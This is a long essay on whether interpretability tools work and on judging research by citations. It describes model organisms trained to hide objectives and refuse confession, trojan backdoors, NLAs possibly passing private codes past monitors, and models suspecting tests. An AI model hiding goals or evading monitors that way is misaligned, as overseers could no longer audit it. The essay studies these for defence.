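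Four teams are too few to separate the value of the tools from the skill of the people, and a team that has learned the answer cannot repeat the test. Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start each attempt without knowing the answer. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model but failed with one trained on data that left out the documents about the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

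### Natural language autoencoders

In a real audit, the data that caused a flaw may be extremely rare, or no specific data may have caused it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether an auditor could find the hidden objective from the model's activations instead. They used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which translates an activation into English and then tries to rebuild the activation from the English alone.

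An NLA has two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description of it. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a list of numbers. At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as a word. The researchers cut off many texts at random points, record the model's activation at each cut, and have Claude Opus 4.5 write a summary of what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They then train the verbaliser to turn the activations into these summaries and the reconstructor to turn the summaries back into the activations.

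The next stage uses reinforcement learning and needs no summaries. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of an activation, and earns more reward for those that let the reconstructor rebuild it more closely. The reconstructor trains at the same time to improve its guesses. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (mean squared reconstruction error) / (mean squared distance of the activations from their average)

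A reconstructor that always guessed the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

An NLA can do well on this score even if its English descriptions are false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that developers validate released NLAs with the same measure they use to train them. The verbaliser could, for example, learn to pass information to the reconstructor in a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this, since the descriptions worked almost as well after being paraphrased or translated into French. But they found many false statements. One NLA reported that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it did not. The rate of such errors stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.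 Statements were more reliable when they described general themes rather than details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring words. Readers can check a quotation against the text, but they cannot check a claim about the model's thoughts that way.

In the auditing game, the researchers knew what the model was hiding. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model, which had learned to please reward models. To win, the agent had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting documented errors in reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder won 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

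NLAs also helped agents that could search all of the training data. But when agents could search only the part containing the documents about the Oxford study, search alone worked well and NLAs did not help further. SAEs did not reliably help in any of these conditions. NLAs mainly helped agents discover why the model behaved oddly, and did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found.

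The choice of layer mattered too, since NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned some of the model's specific biases but not reward models. The inventors also extended an earlier grading rubric because they thought it gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model. This may have favoured their own method, although they adjusted the rubric to match their judgements of 22 reports and finalised it before applying it to all the runs.

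Finding nothing in an audit with a tool like this is weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose the agent finds a real hidden objective 13% of the time and never reports a false one. Someone who initially thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden objective should lower that only to about 47% after one audit that finds nothing.

### Comparing tools on many models

One hidden objective is not enough to rank auditing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in models, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and cheating on programming tests. They planted each in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it, and used two methods of training the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and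 could submit ten guesses each time.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many varied attempts to make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model must use for its answer | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
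| A steering vector for honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second model to write a wide range of prompts and returned all the answers to the agent, without reading anything inside the model being tested. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Five tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. On models given the stronger training, they did nearly four percentage points worse than chat alone.

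A tool can produce the right clue without helping the auditor. On a model that cheated on programming tests, SAEs picked out directions related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The honesty vector hindered the agent because the steered models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and the agent followed up these confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between what a tool reveals and what an agent achieves with it the "tool-to-agent gap". This gap may narrow as agents improve, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best current models.

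In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) address a different problem: a tool can get credit for information that the auditor could have obtained by asking the model. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of them. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a false rule. An agent saw ten decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the rest.

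When the models explained themselves honestly, asking them worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. When they did not, the best tools, which estimate how much a small change to each input would affect the decision, improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. There was no reliable benefit from SAEs, circuit tracing (which maps the steps between input and output), or the logit lens (which reads activations partway through the model as if they were its final output). Zhong and colleagues found that many of the tools mostly detected what the inputs were, rather than which of them determined the answer.

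### Planted and natural flaws

These benchmarks are useful to the extent that planted flaws resemble accidental ones. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the way researchers plant a flaw can change which tools seem to work. They examined 80 of *Pando*'s car-buying models, which had learned by imitating one-word answers. On a test of general conversation, these models achieved 85.7% of the original model's score. Their reasoning on maths problems was also easy to tell apart from the original's.

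Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained the models to follow the same rules by showing them pairs of better and worse answers, a method that did less damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. In a separate set of 19 models with harmless quirks, the logit lens's performance correlated with scores on a general knowledge test at 0.76. Damage to the models may therefore partly explain the logit lens's poor result in *Pando*.

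This weakens an argument that Zhong and colleagues make about their negative results. They argue that tools that do poorly on simple planted rules are unlikely to work in real audits, because real audits are harder. But if planting a rule damages the model and makes it harder to read, finding that rule may not be easier than a real audit.

Planting a flaw can also make a tool look better than it is. Training on a narrow topic tends to leave traces in the activations that a flaw acquired gradually from varied data might not. In the audits by Sheshadri and colleagues, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. They recommend testing tools on many types of model because nobody knows which type is most like a future model with a natural flaw. However, every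 model in their benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not show how often an agent would wrongly report one in a model that has none.

When a model has a natural flaw, researchers can sometimes confirm by other means what a tool suggests about it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected that somebody had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The NLA had led them to a hypothesis they could check without it, much as the electron gun let physicists investigate something other than electrons.

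It is harder to confirm that a model suspects it is being tested, because nobody can observe what the model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied conditions that should make the model more or less suspicious. NLA descriptions mentioned testing more often in tests than in real conversations, and more often when the researchers steered the model towards thoughts of testing. When the researchers made the prompts more realistic, the descriptions mentioned testing as often or less often. These results support using NLAs to compare a model's suspicion between situations, but not to estimate how often it is suspicious.

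In one test, which gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model expressed it in writing. The researchers examined only 50 words or word parts from answers that ran to thousands, but even the NLA's descriptions of activations right beside the written suspicion did not mention it. The researchers could tell that the NLA had missed the suspicion only because the model had written it down.

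## Do citations track whether findings hold up?

Researchers usually cite findings without testing them. Citations could still favour sound work if researchers can tell which findings to trust and cite those more often. We can check this in the social sciences and medicine, where other teams have repeated many published studies.

### Citations of studies that failed to replicate

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared citation counts with replication results for 80 papers. The papers came from three replication projects, which covered psychology journals, economics journals, and *Nature* and *Science*. Each project drew on all the experimental papers that certain leading journals published in a given period, so the replicators could not pick only famous or doubtful results. A paper counted as replicated if the new experiment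 found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. That happened for 39% of the experiments in the full psychology project, 61% of the 18 economics studies and 62% of the 21 studies from *Nature* and *Science*.

By the end of 2019, the papers that replicated had an average of 153 fewer citations than those that failed to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy describe this difference as "cited 153 times less", which is easy to misread as a ratio. It is about a third of the citations that the average paper in the data received. The gap was about 16 citations a year. Papers in *Nature* and *Science* from the same period received around 40 citations a year, and papers in the psychology journals received between three and six.

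The gap stayed about the same after the projects published their results. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that only 12% of later citations of papers that failed to replicate acknowledged the failure or other conflicting evidence. For the psychology papers, that share reached 21% in 2018 and then fell to 7% in 2019.

Some people who cited a failed paper probably did not know it had failed. FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research, is trying to inform them. Its paper *Making Replications Count* describes a browser extension that shows replications beside a paper in search results, and a randomised trial of notifying preprint authors about replication studies. If notified authors change what they cite, ignorance would explain some of the citations to failed papers.

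A study can also collect citations for decades without anyone closely examining its data. A 2002 paper on deadlines and procrastination had more than 2,100 citations by the time a team reported in 2026 that the paper's second study did not replicate. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2026) note that one of the replicators had received the original data files in 2006, and they argue that the files contain evidence of fraud.

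Yet experts often doubted the weak papers in advance. Before the results of the three projects came out, researchers could bet on them in prediction markets, where the price of a bet reflects the traders' combined estimate of the chance that a study will replicate. The prices predicted the outcomes well, and papers with lower prices had more citations. The traders were not necessarily the people citing the papers, but, as in an information cascade, researchers in the field had useful information that citations did not reflect.

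Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journals accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, and that interesting results then attract more citations. They could not test this because they had no data on the papers that journals rejected. Their comparison is also limited because the replicators usually repeated only one result from each paper, sometimes not the main one. In the psychology project taken alone, the citation gap was small and not statistically significant.

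### Raff's reanalysis

Raff (2022) reanalyzed the same data in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* and reached a different conclusion. His first objection is that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts that assumes the variance equals the mean. In the data, the mean was 438 citations and the variance was 504,639. Ignoring this overdispersion makes ordinary differences between papers look like strong evidence.

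This objection alone does not overturn the original result. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy calculated robust standard errors, which estimate uncertainty from the actual spread of the data rather than from the Poisson assumption. But when citation counts vary this much, a few highly cited papers can still shift the average of a sample of 80.

Raff then ran six simple regressions. He used two models, Poisson and the negative binomial, which allows the variance to exceed the mean. He applied each to citation counts from Google Scholar, to counts from Semantic Scholar, and to the Semantic Scholar counts with a set of medical papers added. The table converts his coefficients into ratios of the expected citations of papers that replicated to those of papers that failed to replicate.

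| Citation data | Poisson | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | 1.02 (not significant) | 1.02 (not significant) |
| Semantic Scholar | 1.12 | 86 |
| Semantic Scholar with medical papers | 1.78 | 1.78 |

None of the six shows failed papers receiving more citations, but they do not establish that failed papers receive fewer either. A ratio of 86 is not believable when another model of the same counts gives 1.12, and the best negative binomial model explained less than half a percent of the variation. Raff blames the pooling of fields. If economics papers are cited more than psychology papers and also replicate more often, a pooled comparison will partly compare economics with psychology. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had allowed for this by giving each project its own average.

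The two analyses also used different papers. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy kept only papers that had a prediction market, including 41 of the 100 in the psychology project. Raff could not work out how they had arrived at 80 papers, so he used all 139. This raised the share of psychology papers from about half to nearly three-quarters, and the original gap was smallest in psychology. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy report that their result stays much the same when they add nearly all the missing psychology papers, so the choice of papers may not explain the whole disagreement.

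Raff's preferred model is hierarchical, estimating a separate effect for each field while also drawing on data from the others. It uses each paper's annual citations for up to ten years. With this model, Raff found no relationship between replication and citations in psychology, economics or the *Nature* and *Science* papers. In medicine, papers that replicated received more citations.

So it remains unclear whether failed papers in the social sciences get more citations than sound ones, but neither Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's study nor Raff's preferred model showed that they get fewer. In a broader study, *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, Dougherty and Horne (2022) tested whether citation counts predicted successful replication, strong statistical evidence, or the absence of reporting errors such as a p-value that does not match its test. They used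 190 replication attempts and the statistical tests in 45,144 articles from the behavioural and brain sciences. Citations were a weak and inconsistent predictor, and higher counts sometimes went with lower quality.

### The machine learning sample

Raff found a more encouraging result in machine learning, which is closer to alignment research. Of the 255 papers he tried to replicate, the ones he succeeded in replicating had more citations, as did papers that released their code.

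The sample is a weak basis for conclusions about the whole field. Raff chose many of the papers because they interested him, and he judged whether each was replicable by his own attempt to reproduce it. He probably favoured areas he knew, where he may also have been better at getting methods to work. Clear writing could produce the same correlation, because a well-described method is easier both to reimplement and to build on. Citations would then partly reflect good explanation. Other researchers can check the analysis only approximately, because Raff added noise to the citation data he released. He feared that exact yearly counts would identify the papers he had failed to reproduce and embarrass their authors.

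Raff and colleagues mention a 2024 study that also links code sharing and replication to higher citation counts, but they found very few papers on what rewards scientific rigour in machine learning. The positive result gives some reason to expect citations to be more informative about effect claims in machine learning than in psychology. It is weaker evidence about explanation claims, as batch normalisation suggests.

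### Newer replication projects

More replications could narrow the uncertainty about citations, but the largest recent project has not yet done so. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. About 49% of the papers replicated, and the typical effect was less than half its original size. They left open what distinguishes the papers that replicated.

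A companion study by Abatayo and others, *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, made a first attempt to answer that question by comparing measures of repeatability with other possible signs that a finding is credible. The correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.55. The median was 0.08, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) concludes that broadly applicable shortcuts for establishing reliability are unlikely to exist.

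Some of this weakness comes from the replications themselves. Tyner and colleagues judged success in 13 ways, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 29% to 75%. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, found that with typical sample sizes, one original study and one replication often do not contain enough information to decide whether a finding replicated. If researchers label many sound papers as failures and many unsound ones as successes, a real link between soundness and citations will look weaker than it is. The evidence therefore counts more against a strong link than against a modest one.

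### Highly cited clinical studies

Another approach is to start with the most cited studies and check whether later research supported them. Ioannidis (2005), in *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, identified 49 clinical studies, published in leading medical journals from 1990 to 2003, that each had more than 1,000 citations. He compared each study with later research on the same question that was larger, similar in size, or better controlled. He did the same for 49 less cited studies (median 157 citations), matched for journal, year and whether they were randomised.

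He counted a study as contradicted if it reported a benefit and later research found none. He classed the original effect as initially stronger if later research found a benefit that was at most half as large, short-lived, or limited to fewer patients.

| Outcome | Highly cited studies | Matched studies |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | 7 | 2 |
| Initially stronger effect | 7 | 8 |
| Replicated | 20 | 20 |
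| No comparable later study | 11 | 8 |
| Original study reported no benefit | 4 | 11 |

Among the highly cited studies whose claimed benefits were later tested, 20 held up and 14 did not, compared with 20 and 10 in the matched group. Taken at face value, a huge citation count should slightly lower a reader's confidence that a finding will hold up, multiplying the odds by about 0.7. But the samples are small, and a rough 95% interval for that multiplier runs from about 0.25 to 2, so highly cited studies could also be moderately more reliable. The comparison may also be a little unfair to famous studies, since other researchers have more reason to run a large trial that could refute a famous claim.

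A reader in the 1990s could have learned much more about whether a finding would hold up from the study's design and sample size, which any abstract gives, than from its citation count. Five of the six highly cited studies without randomisation turned out to be wrong or exaggerated, compared with nine of the 39 randomised trials. Those nine trials were also smaller, with a median of 624 patients, compared with 2,165 for the trials that held up or went untested. The two groups of trials had similar median citation counts, 1,427 and 1,542.

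For example, two 1993 studies followed a total of about 127,000 health professionals and found less heart disease among those who took more vitamin E. A trial of 2,002 patients then reported that the vitamin reduced heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths by 47%. All three papers passed 1,000 citations, but a larger randomised trial found no benefit. Tatsioni (2007) examined articles from 1997, 2001 and 2005 that cited the two 1993 studies, and describes how researchers continued to defend the benefit after large trials had contradicted it. Ioannidis notes that by 2005 doctors' guidelines no longer recommended any of the contradicted treatments, although the papers' citation rates had hardly fallen.

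### How much influence interpretability research has had

For interpretability, the main study measures influence on other researchers, not replication. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tested the complaint that interpretability research has little effect on how people build language models. They collected every paper from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on language processing, then added the papers these cited and the papers that cited them. The resulting network contained 185,384 papers. They also surveyed 138 researchers and practitioners, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

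Their definition includes any work meant to deepen understanding of how language systems behave or operate, so a study of where models make mistakes counts even if it doesn't examine their internals. For papers outside the two conferences, they trained a classifier to predict the subject from the title and abstract. On two sets of papers whose subjects they knew, it was right 78% and 88% of the time.

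Interpretability research does well by simple citation counts. A randomly chosen 2023 interpretability paper had a 57% chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen 2023 machine translation paper. Most citations of interpretability papers came from outside the area, though this was also true of other areas. However, the most influential interpretability papers were cited mainly as background, while highly cited papers on other subjects were more often cited for their methods.

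Mosbach and colleagues then looked for signs of deeper use. Semantic Scholar automatically labels a citation "highly influential" when the cited work seems to have mattered a lot to the later paper. The researchers found 456 papers outside interpretability with such a citation to at least one of the ten most cited interpretability papers. Over 33% of the 456 proposed new methods, so interpretability research has helped some researchers develop methods of their own.

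Researchers took different things from the work they cited. Some new ways of prompting models drew on an analysis of how models use the examples in a prompt. Many new methods for reducing bias cited datasets that measure stereotypes. A dataset can be useful even if no one understands what goes on inside a model, so its adoption is at most evidence for an effect claim.

Interpretability work also had less influence on the field's most cited papers. Of the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability, 28 were not highly influenced by any interpretability work, although many of them cited some. The 50 papers mostly introduced popular datasets, models and methods. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the most influential work acknowledges interpretability findings but is probably not driven by them. The count leaves out influence that passes through several papers, or that changes how people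 think without leading to a citation.

In the survey, 60% of respondents who did not work on interpretability said it had given them research ideas, and 65% said it had changed how they thought about what models can do. Of all 138 respondents, 133 considered interpretability work important. Most agreed that progress in language processing between 2019 and 2024 would have been slower without it, but not impossible.

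Respondents who worked in interpretability research, read more of it than of other topics, or often used its concepts all rated its contribution to progress lower than other respondents did. They may know its weaknesses better, or, as Mosbach and colleagues suggest, they may judge the area by its average paper while outsiders mostly see its best-known ones. Either way, enthusiasm from many occasional users is weaker evidence than it seems. When the researchers asked what was missing, a tenth of the answers were about the lack of agreement on which methods are reliable.

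The survey has a selection problem, since people who care about interpretability are more likely to answer questions about it. PhD students made up 41% of respondents, and only one respondent was an industry practitioner who did not do research. The results are therefore very weak evidence about use in products.

A bigger gap for alignment is that the initial set of papers excluded the main machine learning conferences, posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and articles on company blogs such as Anthropic's. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that much work on the inner workings of models appears in these venues, and that they may have missed influential examples. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) found that alignment researchers share ideas through several media to speed up the exchange. A forum post that changes what a dozen researchers work on may receive few formal citations.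 The initial set also ends in 2023, before most of the research on sparse autoencoders in language models.

### Judging safety research by citations

Some evaluators of AI safety organisations have proposed judging the organisations' research by its citations. The case for this is mainly practical, because citations are easy to count and reflect how many other researchers have engaged with a paper. They can also show whether a group's work is reaching machine learning researchers who do not normally think about safety, which may be valuable in itself.

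Citations are a reasonable measure of attention, as long as funders count forum posts and blogs separately. Otherwise, a group that publishes there will look unproductive however good its work is. But funders presumably also want findings that are true. If the pattern in psychology and economics applies to safety research, a group whose main result fails to replicate would lose little under this system, because other papers would keep citing the result and few would mention the failure.

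Dougherty and Horne warn that rewarding citations may also lead researchers to choose fashionable topics, whether or not these address the most important questions in their field. They also list features unrelated to quality that are associated with higher citation counts, including the length of a paper's title, the use of a colon in it, and the size of the researcher's social network. Choosing a title to attract citations does little harm compared with choosing a bad topic, which can waste years.

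In safety research, the incentive to be cited would probably favour new datasets and tests, which other researchers cite each time they report a score on them. It would discourage replications, which tend to attract less interest than new results, and work on problems that few people study yet. For example, a paper on how to oversee systems far more capable than today's could be important but have few researchers to cite it.

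It is hard to say how large this effect would be, because no study described here compares researchers who are rewarded for citations with researchers who aren't. Universities already use citations when they hire and promote, so the researchers whose papers were tested in the replication projects had reason to seek citations. That pressure may partly explain the weak link between citations and soundness.

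Funders could instead ask researchers which findings they expect to hold up. Researchers predicted replication results well in the early prediction markets, but the correlation between predictions and results was more modest in the study by Abatayo and others, with a median of 0.23. A funder could choose some safety papers at random, pay independent teams to replicate them, and let other researchers bet on the results beforehand. This would work for claims about effects, but no replication could settle bets on claims about importance.

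## If practitioners do not use a method, is it worthless?

Interpretability papers are cited often, but Mosbach and colleagues found that they more often change how people think than what they build. Some critics see the lack of practical use as a sign that the research has failed. Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, argued this at length in a 2023 blog series, the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence.

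### Casper's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers have put enormous effort into interpretability. By 2023, one database listed 5,199 papers.
2. Engineers working on real problems rarely choose the resulting tools.
3. If interpretability is going to help make advanced AI safe, it has to produce tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives.

Casper concluded that most of the research had not been very productive, but not that every unused method is worthless. In a 2023 interview with podcast host Daniel Filan, he said that engineers often benefit indirectly from exploratory work, and that a young field could be expected to have few reliable tools.

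Casper mainly blamed poor evaluation. Suppose a researcher generates an image that strongly activates one neuron, and the image looks like a dog. "This neuron detects dogs" is still only a hypothesis. Finding that photos of dogs activate the neuron helps a little, but it might respond to other things too. Casper wanted researchers to test the interpretation by using it, for example by removing the neuron and checking whether the network changes as expected. More generally, he wanted them to show that a tool helps people predict how a network will handle unfamiliar inputs, edit its behaviour, or replace it with a simpler program.

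To see how common such tests were, Casper looked up every paper with "interpretability" in its title at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference. There were four, and he judged that none had an evaluation that would convince an engineer. Four papers are a tiny sample, although searching by title kept him from picking the worst examples.

### The trojan benchmark

Engineers might ignore a tool because it doesn't work, or because it is too expensive or difficult to use. One way to find out which is to give people the tool's output, without making them run it, and see whether it helps them. Casper, Li and colleagues did this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), using bugs they had planted.

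The bugs were trojans, which make a network give a particular wrong answer when its input contains a particular trigger. To plant 12 of them, the researchers took a network that sorts photos into 1,000 categories and trained it further on data with a few deliberately wrong labels. Some triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the network answer "bullfrog" wherever it appeared in a photo. Others were styles, such as the texture of elephant skin, and the network answered "ice cream" for photos redrawn in it. The rest were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the network answer "cicada". The patch and style trojans worked at least 82% of the time, and the object trojans 31% to 43% of the time.

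Trojans are a demanding test because a user's own data may not contain the trigger, and most interpretability tools can only analyse the data they receive. The researchers first gave an easier test to 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a decision. The test images already contained a patch trigger, and the researchers measured how well the highlighting matched the patch. Most of the tools struggled to beat a simple edge detector.

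They then tested nine methods that search for images likely to push the network towards a chosen answer, in the hope that these images would resemble the trigger. For each method, 100 people looked at ten images per trojan and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Even with the best single method, people chose correctly less than half the time on average, and no method worked for the styles. Showing people the images from all nine methods together gave the best results overall, but not by a statistically significant margin.

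The participants did not have to pay for the tools, install them or get access to the network, so these barriers cannot explain the poor results. Lack of expertise might explain some of them, because the participants were members of the public, and specialists might have learned more from the same images. Casper and colleagues were unsure how strongly failure on 12 trojans and a multiple-choice survey counts against a tool. But they suspected that real bugs would be harder to find, because planting a trojan usually creates an unusually strong link between the trigger and the answer.

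The benchmark also became the basis for a contest, described in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024). Entrants tried to beat the best earlier score of 49% and to find four more trojans with secret triggers. Jieun Yun's team set a new record by training an image generator to produce likely triggers, though style triggers remained very hard to find. That team and Angus Nicolson each identified all four secret triggers, including a potted plant that made the network label images "punching bag".

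Both winning methods compared the network with a version that had no trojans. Nicolson's, for example, searched for words that only the altered network was sensitive to. People looking for an accidental bug don't usually have a bug-free copy, so these methods might do less well in practice. Still, tools that looked poor in 2023 had improved a good deal a year later, once researchers had a clear task to work on.

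### Why a working tool might go unused

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, describes several practical barriers to adoption. Most interpretability methods need a model's weights and activations, but companies keep these private for many of the most powerful models. Users also need to understand the model's internals and learn specialised software. Few people will go to that trouble if they can get a similar result by rewriting a prompt.

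Other barriers they describe support Casper's complaint. Journals and conferences accept papers on new methods that have no demonstrated application, while reviewers may dismiss applied work as "merely engineering". Many studies use small models and simplified tasks, such as predicting a single token, and their findings may not carry over to real use, so an engineer may have good reason to ignore them. Even at a 2025 workshop on making interpretability actionable, 21.8% of the submissions had at least one reviewer who considered them insufficiently actionable.

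A tool can also work and still go unused because another works better. One of the hidden behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues planted was scepticism towards proposals to regulate AI. On one version of the model, their auditing agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts using ordinary chat, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with a tool that made the model begin its answers with a variety of openings. An auditor who knew these results would choose the varied openings, which require no access to the model's activations, even though the sparse autoencoder clearly helped too.

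For this reason, Orgad and colleagues want researchers to compare interpretability methods with prompting and further training. They call comparing these methods only with one another "grading on a curve". They acknowledge that many lines of research still lack decisive evidence that interpretability does better than the alternatives for little extra effort.

### When non-use counts as evidence

Let a be the probability that practitioners would be using a method by now if it worked, and b the probability that they would be using it if it didn't. The likelihood ratio from learning that they don't use it is

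(1 − a) / (1 − b)

A ratio well below 1 should make a reader much less confident in the method, but the ratio can be that low only if a is high. And a can be high only if practitioners know about the method, can afford it, have access to whatever it needs, and already have the problem it is meant to solve.

Suppose a well-known free program is meant to find mislabelled examples in training data. Any team that trains models can run it on its own data, correct the labels and see whether the model improves. After several years, such a program might have an 80% chance of being in common use if it worked, and a 5% chance if it didn't. If nobody uses it, the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21, so a reader who started out 50% confident that it worked should drop to about 17%.

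Consider a method for finding out whether a model is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. It requires the model's weights and weeks of work by specialists. Few people outside the field have heard of it, and most companies don't suspect their models of having secret goals. If each of the four conditions for using it (access to the weights, specialist time, awareness of the method and a suspicion to test) independently has a 50% chance of being met, practitioners would have only about a 6% chance of using the method even if it worked. If b, the chance that they would use it if it didn't work, is 1%, the likelihood ratio for non-use is about 0.95, and the reader's confidence that the method works should fall only from 50% to 49%.

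These probabilities are invented, but many alignment techniques are more like the second example. A technique designed for future systems addresses a problem that practitioners don't have yet, so their lack of interest is weak evidence about whether the technique will be important.

Counting more people who don't use a method may not help either, because people can copy each other's decisions. In an information cascade where each person's private evidence is right 70% of the time, the crowd's rejection of the method has a likelihood ratio of about 0.33, whether the crowd is ten people or ten thousand.

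Users can also overlook a good method that is available to them. In the audits by Sheshadri and colleagues, the most successful tool had the audited model continue texts outside the chat format, but it helped only when a second model wrote those texts. When agents had to write their own, they did not use the tool at all in two-thirds of the audits. These users were AI agents, but busy engineers may also ignore a method until somebody makes it easy to use well.

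### Research that pays off late

Some research becomes useful long after people have dismissed it. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, points out that number theory seemed irrelevant until modern encryption, and that people once mocked neural networks as a dead end. Anyone judging these fields by their practical use at the time would have badly underestimated them. But these examples were chosen because they succeeded. Many more obscure fields may never have become useful, so the examples do not show how often this happens.

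Potts also argues that interpretability has already improved AI systems. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a leading image classifier using a new method for explaining a network's decisions. Orgad and colleagues mention a 2025 robotics study in which researchers identified harmful training demonstrations and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. These cases show that some interpretability research has been useful. However, Potts also counts informal analysis of how networks learn and behave, which has contributed to most major advances. Casper's complaint was mostly about specialised tools, so the success of informal analysis does not answer it.

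Potts largely agrees with the critics about safety. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards users. As far as the public knows, people discovered this from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's instructions. Potts would have been convinced if interpretability had played a meaningful part, but still had no success story to point to. If Potts's livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests start to fail. Someone can therefore choose not to rely on a method today and still think it will be important.

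How long researchers should wait for a method to prove useful is controversial. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and towards solving safety problems directly. One critic objected that if researchers have to explain in advance how their work will be useful, they will miss the most important discoveries. Newton, the critic argued, could hardly have predicted what people would do with mechanics, especially before he had worked it out. A defender of the team's approach replied that the vast majority of progress comes from less ambitious work, and that it can substantially reduce the risks from AI even if no single result solves alignment.

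Part of their disagreement was about what counts as success. The critic preferred research that, if it worked, would let people know in advance that a system was safe. The defender thought methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody could be sure beforehand that they would. Such a method would be worth using now, but its use would not confirm that it was good enough.

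*the pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a different worry, that researchers may drop work that improves understanding if interpretability tools have to beat black-box methods, which look only at a model's inputs and outputs. That would be a loss if the understanding later proved useful. But even without that requirement, researchers would need some way to check whether their work produced understanding. Casper's suggestion of using explanations to predict how a network will handle unfamiliar inputs could help, because an explanation can pass that test before anyone has a practical use for it.

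Casper gave Filan three reasons for emphasising practical work. Very powerful AI might arrive soon, leaving little time for basic research to become useful. Most interpretability research in AI safety was already about basic understanding, so he wanted a better balance. Practical tasks also show sooner whether a field is making progress. Time pressure is the main difference from Potts's historical examples, since it mattered much less whether number theory became useful in one century or the next.

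### The complaint in late 2026

Practitioners now use interpretability, as AI companies run some monitors that read activations in their products. More practitioners also have problems that these tools are meant to solve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading what a model writes has been an easy alternative to looking inside it, but it is becoming less useful. Developers also have to investigate real misbehaviour, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and often want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.

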